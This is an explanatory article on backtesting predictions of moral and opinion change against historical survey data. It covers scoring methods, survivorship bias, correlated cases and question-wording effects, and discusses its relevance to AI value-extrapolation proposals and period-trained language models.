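# Backtesting predictions of moral and opinion change against historical data

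## What a backtest of moral change is and what it is meant to show

In a backtest, a forecaster uses only information from before a past date to predict later events whose outcomes are already on record. Financial analysts, for example, test a trading rule on old prices before risking money on it. A backtest of moral change measures how well a sociologist, a statistical formula or a language model could have predicted what a population would come to approve or condemn.

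Suppose a forecaster in 1988 had been asked how Americans would regard same-sex marriage thirty years later. That year, interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American opinion, first asked people whether they agreed that "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports that 10.7% of 1,417 respondents agreed, 67.6% disagreed, and the rest took neither side or had no opinion. By 2022 the proportions had roughly reversed, and *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) reports 67.5% agreement.

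Little in the survey data of 1988 pointed to wider acceptance of same-sex relationships. Between 1973 and 1988, the share of GSS respondents who said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "always wrong" rose slightly, from 69.7% to 74.6%, and it began to fall only after 1991. Scholars with twenty more years of evidence also misjudged the change. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) cites scholars who, in books published between 2008 and 2014, thought same-sex marriage so unlikely to come soon that campaigning for it would probably backfire. That was a reasonable view in 2008, when 39% of adults were in favour, two states allowed such marriages, and supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referenda in a row.

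### The parts of a backtest

| Part | What it is | In the 1988 test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | The past date at which the forecaster stands | The end of 1988 |
| Permitted information | Everything the forecaster may use, all of it from before the forecast date | Surveys, newspapers, books and court rulings up to then |
| Question set | The attitudes to forecast, each with its exact wording and target year | Agreement that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, alongside other GSS questions |
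| Recorded outcome | The later measurement of opinion | 67.5% agreement in 2022 |
| Baseline | The forecast that a simple rule gives | "No change": 11.8% agreement |
| Score | The size of the forecaster's error, compared with the baseline's | See below |

Several of these parts, including the forecast date, need more care than is apparent from the table. GSS staff now archive their data about six months after the interviews end. On that schedule, a forecast dated to the summer of 1988 could not have used the 1988 figures.

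The table's baseline is 11.8%, while Smith reports 10.7% because he counts people who gave no opinion. Excluding them from his figures gives 11.6%, the number in *Moving a Mountain*, and Rosenfeld's later addendum has 11.8%. A one-point gap doesn't matter here, but it would for an attitude that moved by only three or four points, so the tester has to choose the counting rule beforehand.

The outcome is harder to establish because the question's wording changed. A thirty-year forecast made in 1988 should be checked against 2018, when 67.6% agreed. But from 2006 to 2018 the interviewers, apparently by oversight, read out the statement without the word "should". After the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, an opponent could agree that same-sex couples "have the right to marry" as a description of the law. The 2022 round used the original wording, so it is the better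 outcome to use even though it comes four years late. The 2021 round also used the original wording, and 64.4% agreed, but the pandemic had forced the survey to switch from face-to-face interviews to web and telephone, and Rosenfeld cautions that this change alone could explain the dip.

With an outcome and a baseline in hand, the tester can compute a score. For a forecast given as a percentage, a common form is

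skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| ÷ |baseline − outcome|

where 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than the baseline and a negative number is worse. Suppose the forecaster of 1988 had said 30%. The error is 37.5 points, the "no change" rule misses by 55.7, and the skill is 0.33. A forecaster who extended the drift of the 1980s and said 5% would score −0.12. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a majority will agree by 2022, the forecaster gives a probability and the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between that probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so that lower is better. Someone who in 1988 gave a majority a 5% chance would score 0.90, and someone who gave it 30% would score 0.49. Both were on the wrong side, but the second was less confident about it.

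None of this arithmetic means much for a single question, because a lucky guess and a good method look the same. It also matters which questions go into the set. Same-sex marriage is an extreme case: Rosenfeld finds that support rose by 1.67 percentage points a year, against an average movement, up or down, of 0.34 points across 504 GSS attitudes. Many attitudes hardly move. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to legal abortion; in 2016 the figure was 43.9%. A forecaster who predicts a great liberal shift on every question will look brilliant on marriage and foolish on abortion, and a question set made up of famous moral revolutions would never expose the habit. (When the tester scores a whole set, the errors are added up before the division. Otherwise a question on which opinion stood still, where the baseline's error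 is close to zero, would swamp the rest.)

### Why anyone wants such a test

Forecasts of public opinion are useful to political parties and pollsters. Interest in *moral* backtests comes instead from proposals that AI systems should serve what people would approve of after reflection, which may differ from what they ask for now.

The best-known of these is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on the goal that a future superintelligent AI ought to have. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In the essay's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, since he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from single facts to moral views, and from one person to all of humanity. He argues that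 the AI should first act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agree. One of his reasons is moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to those who lived with it, and he expects that some common practice of today will later horrify people in the same way.

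Similarly, on informed-preference accounts in ethics, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she had full information and thought clearly.

Anyone who builds on such ideas needs an estimate of idealized endorsement, meaning what a person or group would approve of after being better informed and reflecting carefully. Nobody can look that up, and as Yudkowsky points out, calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not make it so. In the case of the boxes, someone can open them and ask Fred again. But no one can interview the better-informed and more reflective version of an entire society, because it never comes into existence. It may not even have a definite view. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in the extrapolation "spread" and contradictions among a person's wishes "muddle."

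People in the past learned things, argued and changed their minds, and for some questions interviewers recorded their later opinions. No one can observe where reflection would lead people now, so a tester can compare a method's predictions with these records instead. The hope is that a method able to predict the opinions of 2022 from those of 1988 has picked up something about how moral views develop, and that the same skill would help it predict where reflection would lead people today. Whether the skill transfers in this way is much harder to establish than whether the method predicts past changes.

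Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of benchmarks along these lines. They worry that AI systems that learn present values will pass them back to users and so help to entrench today's moral mistakes. They took texts from the 13th to the 21st century, tuned a pair of language models on each century's writing to stand in for its people, and reduced each model's answers to moral questions to a list of 19 numbers. In the PG-Predict challenge, an algorithm receives each century's preferences in turn and earns points when the AI it trains comes close to the values of centuries it has not yet reached. The scoring formula gives more weight to later centuries, because a match with the last century can count at every step of the sum, while a match with the first can count at most once.

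This score measures agreement with later centuries. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a measure of progress, which is accurate only if later values are better. A practical weakness is that the models standing in for past centuries are versions of Llama 3, which was trained on a great deal of recent text before it was tuned on medieval or Victorian writing.

### Present opinion, later consensus and idealized endorsement

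Three terms help to prevent the easy mistake of assuming that later views are better. Present opinion is what people believe at the forecast date. Later consensus is what most people in the society came to believe afterwards, whatever the cause. Idealized endorsement is what people at the forecast date would approve of if they had better information and reflected carefully.

An invented case shows how all three can differ. Suppose a country has rules on how tightly farmers may cage their hens, and survey respondents can choose to keep the rules, ban cages altogether, or abolish the rules. Today most people choose to keep them. Over the next twenty years, food prices climb, the egg industry advertises heavily, and most people come to favor abolishing the rules. But suppose that if today's respondents had visited farms with and without cages, learned how much a ban would add to the price of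 an egg, and discussed it for some weeks, most would have chosen to ban cages. Present opinion is then to keep the rules, later consensus is to abolish them, and idealized endorsement is to ban cages. A backtest would score "abolish" as correct and "ban" as an error, even though "ban" correctly predicts idealized endorsement, which is what Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to work out.

In the United States, agreement with same-sex marriage rose from about 11% in 1988 to about two-thirds in 2022. We don't know whether the Americans of 1988 would have moved towards the later view if they had reflected. Many people assume so, and they may be right, but the survey figures cannot confirm it. Rosenfeld suggests two main causes of the shift. One is the growing number of people who learned that a friend or relative was gay, which looks a good deal like becoming better informed. The other is Bill Clinton's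 1992 presidential campaign, which gave the cause a powerful ally, though following a popular candidate is not obviously a form of reflection.

The later consensus also depends on the end date the tester chooses. In the 2010 GSS, 46% agreed with same-sex marriage and 40% disagreed, so a test that ended there would have found no majority on either side. A trend may also stop. According to Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, the long rise in support for legal same-sex marriage had halted by May 2024, when 69% supported it, about level with the 71% of the previous two years.

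### Where the recorded outcomes come from

Memory is not a reliable enough record for a backtest. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes an "illusion of moral decline", in which people consistently rate others today as less kind, honest and good than people used to be, although in repeated surveys people's ratings of their contemporaries have stayed fairly level. People who lived through a period also know what came next, which affects their accounts of it. A backtest therefore needs answers recorded at the time, to questions that were asked again later.

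Most tests draw on a handful of survey programmes. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the GSS with random samples of American adults since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and about every two years since. The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and covers a large group of countries in waves several years apart. Among other things, its respondents rate on a ten-point scale how far acts such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified. In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which dates from the mid-1980s, national research teams agree to add the same block of questions to their own surveys each year. Topics such as family roles, religion and the role of government recur at intervals.

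### Language models as forecasters

Language models are of interest partly because a human expert cannot unlearn the last forty years. A language model is a program trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Its makers collect a very large body of writing, the training data, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. Its information about the world comes from the training data and from whatever a user types in. The training data is supposed to contain no text from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

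A model with a recent training cutoff may make a good "forecast" from 1988 only because it remembers what happened. This is a form of look-ahead bias (inflated accuracy caused by access to information from after the forecast date). A model whose cutoff falls before the forecast date cannot recall the outcome. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk that helped to popularize the idea, proposes training a model only on text up to 2019 and then checking how well it forecasts the years to 2024. The talk covers events and inventions rather than moral questions, but the same design can be used to test forecasts of moral change.

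The more thorough solution is a period-trained model, which is trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen historical date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one in *Introducing talkie*, with a cutoff at the end of 1930, trained on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law. Some later text still got through the filters, and the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

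Yakura and colleagues point out that conversing with a period-trained model does not establish what people of the period believed, because the model reflects what people printed and what archives kept. In a backtest, such a model can therefore supply the forecast, but the starting point and the outcome still have to come from surveys. A cutoff of 1930 falls before regular opinion polling, so there is no figure for that year from which to compute even a "no change" baseline.

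### The order of work

A tester who wants to run a backtest proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Choose the attitudes and countries by a rule that does not depend on how opinion turned out, and count how many of the cases are independent of one another.
2. Check that interviewers asked the same question, in the same way, at the start and at the end.
3. Fix the forecast date, the target year and the rule for counting answers.
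4. Assemble the permitted information and remove anything from after the forecast date. For a language model, this includes checking what its training data contained.
5. Compute the baselines.
6. Collect the forecasts, with probabilities where possible, before anyone compares them with the outcomes.
7. Score the forecasts and the baselines on the same questions.
8. Ask what caused the changes that the forecaster got right, before treating the score as evidence about idealized endorsement.

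## Choosing the historical cases and counting the independent ones

Most people asked to name a great moral change will say the abolition of slavery, votes for women or gay rights, which were all successful campaigns. Building a question set from such examples introduces survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from testing only on moral changes that succeeded and lasted.

When a tester lists historical cases from memory, the list consists of changes that succeeded. At any moment reformers are pressing for dozens of changes, and nobody can tell which will succeed. Later generations grow up with the ones that do, learn about them in school and think of them as progress, but mostly forget the campaigns that failed. The rule "opinion becomes more liberal" then gets every case on the list right because the tester left out the failures.

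Hindsight also affects which causes people count as liberal. In 1910, many of the Americans who wanted votes for women also wanted to ban alcohol, and a fair number wanted the state to sterilize people they considered unfit. People today count women's suffrage as progress, but not the other two causes. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a skeptic who argues that anyone who accepts the mainstream values of their time will think them closer to the truth than earlier values, so the past would look like progress even if values had changed at random. Some causes that won could also have lost, and historians still argue about whether abolition was inevitable.

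The effect on a score can be large. The table below describes an invented country where interviewers asked six moral questions in 1980 and again in 2010. The rule being tested predicts that the liberal side gains 20 points on every question.

| Question (invented) | Liberal side, 1980 | Liberal side, 2010 | Rule's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow divorce on request | 20% | 50% | 10 | 30 |
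| Allow women to serve as judges | 30% | 52% | 2 | 22 |
| Allow contraception for the unmarried | 40% | 58% | 2 | 18 |
| Allow assisted suicide | 45% | 46% | 19 | 1 |
| Abolish the death penalty | 50% | 38% | 32 | 12 |
| Allow abortion on request | 35% | 33% | 22 | 2 |

If a tester remembers only the three reforms at the top, the rule's errors total 14 points and those of "no change" total 70, which gives a skill of 0.80. On all six questions, the same rule's errors total 87 points and those of "no change" total 85. The skill is then −0.02, so the rule does no better than predicting no change.

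### Causes that failed, reversed or stalled

History has plenty of cases like those in the lower half of that table. The temperance movement spent most of a century persuading Americans that drink was a moral evil, and in 1919 it won a constitutional ban on the sale of alcohol. The country repealed the ban in 1933. Temperance would therefore count as a moral revolution in a test that ended in 1925 but as a failure in one that ended in 1940. Eugenics had a similar rise and fall. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1907, about thirty states eventually had one, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. Educated opinion later turned against eugenics. Both cases are hard to include in a survey-based test, because regular polling began only in the mid-1930s and laws are an uncertain guide to what most people thought.

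There are good figures for the death penalty. Gallup has asked Americans since 1936 whether they favor it for a person convicted of murder, and 59% did that year. Support stood at 68% in 1953 and then fell to 42% in 1966, the only time in the series that opponents outnumbered supporters. Gallup's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Lowest in More Than 40 Years* links the low point to legal and philosophical challenges to capital punishment from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Support then climbed to 80% in 1994 and has fallen since, with interruptions. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, puts it at 49%, the first reading under half since 1971. Angelus News' *Poll* reports that 45% were opposed and that Gallup regards the 49% as statistically similar to the 52% of 2025. The interviews began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee, which may have affected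 some answers.

Almost any simple forecaster would do badly on this series. A forecaster in 1966 who extended the decline since 1953, two points a year, would have predicted zero support by 1987, but support was 79% in 1988. A forecaster in 1994 who extended the rise since 1966 would have predicted 123% support in 2026. Yet a forecaster who predicted "no change" in 1936 would have been off by only one point eighty years later, when 60% were in favor.

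Attitudes toward abortion are the usual example of stable opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion, 1995-2026* (2026), the share of Americans who think abortion should be legal in all or most cases is 60% in 1995, 51% in 2006 and 60% again in January 2026. How stable opinion looks depends partly on which years and which question one picks. Gallup offers more options, and for about 25 years a majority wanted abortion to be legal in only a few circumstances or in none. In May 2022, just after the leak of a draft ruling that would end the constitutional right to abortion, 53% wanted it legal in all or most circumstances. The split has been close since then, with 48% for broad legality and 49% against in 2026. A tester who classifies abortion attitudes as stable should therefore name the survey series used.

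Support for same-sex marriage, the best-known success, has fallen somewhat. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), national support was 65% in May 2026, six points below its peak. Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%. Support fell six points among independents and did not change among Democrats. Nobody knows yet whether this is a pause or a reversal, so a tester who scores the question today has to treat the outcome as provisional.

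Support for legal marijuana shows why a cause shouldn't be judged a failure too early. When the GSS first asked about legalization in 1973, 20% of adults were in favor. By 1987 support had slipped to 17%, and fourteen years of data suggested that it would not grow, but in 2018 it was 67%. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022), which reports these figures, also finds that the share of Americans who thought extramarital sex "always wrong" rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018, a conservative shift that accounts of the sexual revolution seldom dwell on.

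### Choosing questions without looking at the answers

The remedy is to pick questions by an outcome-blind sampling rule, one that someone could have applied on the forecast date. The simplest such rule is to include every moral question that interviewers asked in the base year. The tester decides what counts as a moral question before looking at any later figures and keeps every question that qualifies, including those on which opinion did not change.

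Gallup's annual list of moral issues makes a convenient small sample. Each May, Gallup's interviewers read out a set of behaviors and ask whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The May 2001 list had twelve items. Their starting figures are in Gallup (2006) and the latest ones are in Gallup (2026).

| Behavior | Morally acceptable, 2001 | Morally acceptable, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
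| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% | 62% | +22 |
| Divorce | 59% | 74% | +15 |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman | 53% | 65% | +12 |
| Suicide | 13% | 21% | +8 |
| Abortion | 42% | 49% | +7 |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 9% | +2 |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Married people having an affair | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Wearing animal fur | 60% | 57% | −3 |
| Cloning animals | 31% | 27% | −4 |
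| The death penalty | 63% | 52% | −11 |
| Medical testing on animals | 65% | 45% | −20 |

(Gallup's interviewers said "homosexual behavior" in 2001, so the top row compares two wordings. The 2026 figures have a margin of error of five points, and the five small changes in the middle may be noise.)

Suppose a forecaster in 2001 expected people to grow more permissive and predicted a ten-point rise on every item. On the five items at the top, the forecaster's errors add up to 24 points, against 64 for "no change", which gives a skill of 0.63. On all twelve items, which were chosen blind, the errors add up to 130 points against 104, and the skill falls to −0.25.

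But a forecaster who predicts a *liberal* shift does better than one who predicts a *permissive* shift, because liberals tend to be less accepting of executions, fur and animal experiments. Suppose the forecaster treats the side that Democrats favored in Gallup's 2006 breakdown by party as the liberal one, predicts a ten-point move that way, and predicts no change on the three items where the parties barely differed (affairs and both kinds of cloning). The errors now total 58, and the skill is 0.44. A strict backtest would need a party breakdown from 2001, and the ten points are arbitrary, but all seven items that moved by more than five points did move in the liberal direction. When Gallup reviewed its whole list in 2025, it likewise found that every item had either moved that way or shown no significant change since its first reading.

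So the liberal rule can still do decently on an outcome-blind sample, as it did between 2001 and 2026, and a cleverer forecaster has to beat it. With a later starting date, the rule would have done much worse. From 2022 to 2026, the share of people who found gay or lesbian relations acceptable fell from 71% to 62%. The share fell from 71% to 57% for gambling and from 46% to 35% for sex between teenagers.

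Hout used a far larger sample of 283 variables. He took every GSS question asked at least four times over at least twenty years, left out those about other people such as parents and spouses, and combined some of the rest. To decide which answers were liberal, he checked how each one correlated with where respondents placed themselves on a scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". This is much safer than labeling the winning side liberal, which would make the rule "opinion becomes more liberal" true by definition.

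Hout's selection rule is nearly outcome-blind, but it relies on knowing which questions would still be in use twenty years later, which nobody could have known in 1972. Survey staff drop questions for reasons related to the answers. The GSS had 14 measures of racial attitudes in the 1970s, but most of the answers were already quite liberal by 1980, and the staff replaced several of the questions with ones that better fit current debates. A tester who requires a long series loses such settled issues. It is better to start with the full list from the base year and report how many questions have no later data.

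No sampling rule can select questions that surveys never asked. Survey staff write questions about matters already in dispute, so an issue usually enters the record only after people have begun campaigning about it. A test that took every moral question from the 1972 GSS would miss same-sex marriage, which the survey first asked about in 1988, and Gallup did not ask about the morality of changing one's gender until 2021. A good score on survey questions is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster can spot a moral issue before anyone is arguing about it.

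The period before polling is even harder to study. A tester who wants to study attitudes to slavery in 1780 has to rely on sermons, pamphlets, newspapers and parliamentary debates. Literate and powerful people wrote most of these, while enslaved people and the poor left comparatively few documents. Successful movements also tend to have successors who preserve their papers, publish their letters and write their histories, whereas the papers of a failed movement may have been destroyed. An archive of moral argument therefore has some survivorship bias before the tester chooses anything from it.

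### Why five hits out of five mean little

If a forecaster correctly predicts the direction of change on five issues out of five, how impressive that is depends on how often a simple rule, such as always predicting a liberal shift, would have been right. Hout's data provide an estimate. Among the 224 opinion and attitude variables whose trends he classified, 51% became more liberal over time, 11% became more conservative, 12% showed no trend, and 26% had no political lean. Of those that moved in a liberal or conservative direction, about 82% became more liberal. The imbalance was greater when he compared younger generations with older ones, at 62% to 5%.

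Call it 80%. Someone who answers "more liberal" every time, with no understanding of the issues, has an 0.8 chance of being right on each. If the issues are independent, the chance of five hits in a row is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

This person would get a perfect record in one test out of three. By convention, researchers take a result seriously when luck would produce it less than 5% of the time. With an 80% chance of being right on each issue, this person would get thirteen in a row right 5.5% of the time and fourteen in a row 4.4% of the time, so a perfect record needs at least fourteen issues to meet that standard. A forecaster who makes some mistakes needs to be tested on more issues. On forty independent issues, the simple rule would get 32 right on average, and a forecaster would need at least 37 right for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

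A tester can learn more from the same data by looking at the issues where the liberal rule fails. A forecast in the 1970s that Americans would become more tolerant of sex before marriage would have surprised hardly anyone. A forecast that they would also become less tolerant of affairs would have been much more informative, because the liberal rule always gets that issue wrong. Scoring the size of each change, as the skill formula does, helps for the same reason.

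### Forty questions may amount to three

This arithmetic assumes that the issues are independent, but moral attitudes in one country are not, because they share causes. One is cohort replacement, the change in average opinion that occurs as older generations die and younger ones enter the population. The same young adults replace the same old people on every question. In Hout's analysis, differences between generations were larger than changes within them for 195 of the 283 variables, so this process contributed to many of the trends.

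Two survey questions sometimes measure nearly the same thing. Hout tracks support for the civil liberties of a gay man and of an atheist, meaning whether each should be allowed to give a speech, have his book in the library and teach in a college. The two trends look so similar that both may reflect views about free speech more than views about gay people or atheists. Hout is cautious about this, because support for the same liberties for communists and racists changed less. Still, a tester who counted correct forecasts on both questions as two separate successes would be partly double-counting.

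Political events can also move a whole group of attitudes. As Republican support for same-sex marriage has declined, the share of Republicans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable has fallen 21 points since 2022, and the share who accept changing one's gender has fallen from 22% to 5% since 2021. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programs during these years. A forecaster would probably have got all three declines right or all three wrong, depending on whether they foresaw that campaign.

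Even an error in a single survey can make the results for different items move together. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of its 20 behaviors fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. The five were birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. The interviewers may have reached a slightly stricter group of people than usual, or a change in moral outlook may have lowered acceptance of all five, though it is hard to think of what that change would be. Either way, the five drops may well share a cause, which would then affect all five outcomes in a backtest ending in May 2026.

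Adding countries brings a similar difficulty. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent. Neighboring peoples might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor. Ten societies with the same custom might then be one case that had spread. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. It is worse for modern states, which share churches, films, treaties and campaign organizations. Much of Europe abolished the death penalty partly because European institutions required it for membership. Many countries gave women the vote within a few years of the First World War. A forecaster can use such borrowing by watching the countries that change first, but each country that follows adds less evidence than one that changed independently.

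The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. It is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases in hand. Suppose the forecaster's scores on n issues all have variance σ², and the scores on any two issues have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always go up and down together. The variance of the average score is then

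σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 40 issues and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent issues, n_eff, is 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 40 ÷ 12.7, or about 3. Survey statisticians make the same correction when a sample includes several people from one village, since neighbors tend to give similar answers.

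If forty issues carry about as much information as three, predicting all forty directions correctly is roughly like predicting three independent ones correctly, and the liberal rule would do that about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The conversion is rough because the formula applies to averages, not to runs of correct predictions. But it shows that the standard of 37 out of 40 is far too lenient for issues this closely linked.

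The correlation between issues, r, is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. To measure whether two issues tend to move together, a tester needs to see them move many times, but data from one country over one period show each moving only once. The tester should therefore report a range for the number of independent issues. Forty issues count as about eight independent ones if r is 0.1, and about two if r is 0.5.

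### What more issues, countries and periods add

Adding issues raises n_eff only towards a limit of 1 ÷ r, which is 3.3 when the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, going from forty issues to four hundred raises n_eff from 3.1 to 3.3. Choosing less closely related issues helps more. Smith found in *General Liberalism and Social Change in Post World War II America* that the postwar shift was uneven, with attitudes to race relations, religion, civil liberties and abortion moving most consistently in the liberal direction and other subjects not following the same path. Ten questions on ten subjects may therefore provide more independent evidence than forty about sex and marriage.

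More respondents make the measured change more precise, but they do not add cases. Even with more than 64,000 interviews, as for some of Hout's variables, the result is still one change in one country.

Adding countries can help a good deal if their scores are only weakly correlated. Ten countries whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, as might be true of close neighbors, count as about 1.8 independent ones, while ten with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3. If the links between countries operate separately from the links between issues, the two effective numbers multiply, so forty issues in ten loosely connected countries give 3.1 × 5.3, or about 17 independent cases. Those 400 pairs of issue and country are just enough for the test of fourteen straight hits. Researchers have tested one theory of moral change on 33 issues in 94 societies, which makes up to 3,102 pairs, but correlations reduce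 the effective number there too.

Schwitzgebel would like a survey of values across many cultures and several centuries, to find out whether they drift at random or tend towards particular points. He expects it would be difficult to do well. One reason to cover many cultures is that a single culture's values might move in the same direction for decades or centuries by chance, which could easily be mistaken for a law of history.

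Extra periods can test a forecaster on a different direction of change, which extra issues and countries often cannot. In 1980, Smith counted abortion among the most consistent liberal trends, but in Hout's data for 1972 to 2018 it ranks 237th out of 283 for total change. Around 1990 the liberal shift as a whole seemed in doubt. James Davis, the founder of the GSS, followed 42 of its items from the early 1970s to the late 1980s and asked, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, whether the great shift since the Second World War had ended. Hout, with thirty more years of surveys, found that many of the conservative trends had reversed in the 1990s and later. Doing well in both periods is therefore better evidence of a forecaster's skill than doing well on a hundred questions from the later one.

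However, the periods must not overlap. A forecast from 1988 to 2018 and another from 1989 to 2019 share 29 of their 30 years and are practically the same test. The GSS began in 1972, so it can supply two separate periods so far for attitude changes that take 25 years.

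## Checking that a survey series measured the same attitude throughout

A backtest scores forecasts against a recorded change, so that change has to reflect a real shift in opinion. Published percentages can also move because pollsters changed the question, the answer options or the kind of people they reached. If a switch to web interviews adds eight points to a figure, someone who predicted an eight-point rise gets a perfect score even though opinion didn't change.

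### Wording, order and answer options

Approval of interracial marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in July 2021 (*U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021), one of the largest shifts in Gallup's history. But the interviewers named different groups over the years, according to the footnotes in Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007).

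| Years | Groups named in the question | Approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | "White and colored people" | 4% | – |
| 1968–1978 | "Whites and non-whites" | 20% to 36% | +16 |
| 1983–2021 | Black people and white people | 43% to 94% | +51 |

The main text of the same article gives "whites and non-whites" as the 1958 wording, so a tester should look up the original questionnaire. The version used from 1968 to 1978 is strictly a different question, since "non-whites" includes Asian Americans and Native Americans. As a precaution, a tester can add up only the changes between readings that named the same groups, which total 67 of the 90 points. The other 23 points fall in the two gaps where the wording changed, and even if all of them were artifacts, the remaining shift would be very large.

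The 1958 reading is also odd because Carroll gives 4% both for all adults and for white adults. Carroll has no separate figure for Black adults until 1968, when 56% approved. If a tenth of the 1958 respondents had been Black and had approved at that rate, the total would have been about 9%. Either far fewer Black Americans approved in 1958 than in 1968, or the poll hardly reached them.

Approval also jumped from 48% in 1994 to 64% in 1997, with no change in wording. The 1994 interviews took three days and the 1997 ones took eight weeks, so Gallup may have asked the question in a different kind of survey, after different questions. Question order can affect answers a lot. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 37% said yes when this question came first, compared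 with 73% when it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because people wanted to be even-handed.

A survey question can change in meaning even when its wording stays the same. The GSS asks whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain "than it is now". Most American states introduced no-fault divorce in the 1970s and early 1980s. Someone who had wanted it all along would have answered "easier" before the reform and "stay as is" afterwards. The figures would then show a conservative shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

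Survey staff can measure the effect of a question's wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign each respondent one of two versions. The GSS has long asked some respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor", and far more people favor increased spending when asked the second version. Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024) describe a newer GSS experiment with answer options in *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*. When GSS interviewers ask whether marijuana should be legal, they don't offer "no opinion" as an answer, but they record it if a respondent volunteers it. A web page must either show the option or omit it, so the staff showed it to a random subset of web respondents.

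| Marijuana should be: | Legal | Not legal | No opinion | Legal, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, in person or by phone | 59.0% | 34.1% | 6.9% | 63.4% |
| 2022, in person or by phone | 67.8% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| 2021–22, web, option hidden | 74.6% | 25.2% | 0.2% | 74.7% |
| 2021–22, web, option shown | 61.7% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 74.8% |

Support rose by 16 points after 2018 on one web version and by 3 on the other. A forecaster who had predicted 70% would have a skill of 0.71 against the first and −2.07 against the second. Leaving out people with no opinion removes the discrepancy, since the two versions then agree almost exactly. (It also explains part of the difference between the 59% here and the 67% that some analysts give for 2018.)

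That rule doesn't work for every question. Among web respondents who took a side, the share saying that most people can be trusted was 35% when "it depends" was hidden and 28% when it was on the screen. The people who switched to "it depends" would disproportionately have said that most people can be trusted. Sparkman and colleagues also tested whether showing abortion questions together in a grid or one at a time affected the answers, and found no difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

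### The move from face-to-face interviews to the web

After the pandemic interrupted the GSS's face-to-face interviews, 88% of the 2021 respondents filled in a web questionnaire. The 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed the two methods. The response rate also fell, from 60% in 2018 to 17% in 2021. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* mentions this drop when explaining a complication for its forecasts from 2018 to 2020.

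A low response rate does harm only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The error in an average is

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

If people who answer surveys are ten points less likely than people who don't to believe that the Bible is the literal word of God, a survey with a 60% response rate underestimates that belief by 4 points, and one with a 17% response rate underestimates it by 8.3. A fall in the response rate from 60% to 17% would therefore make belief appear to drop by more than four points even if no one's beliefs changed. Statisticians weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but they can't do the same for devoutness because they have no census of it.

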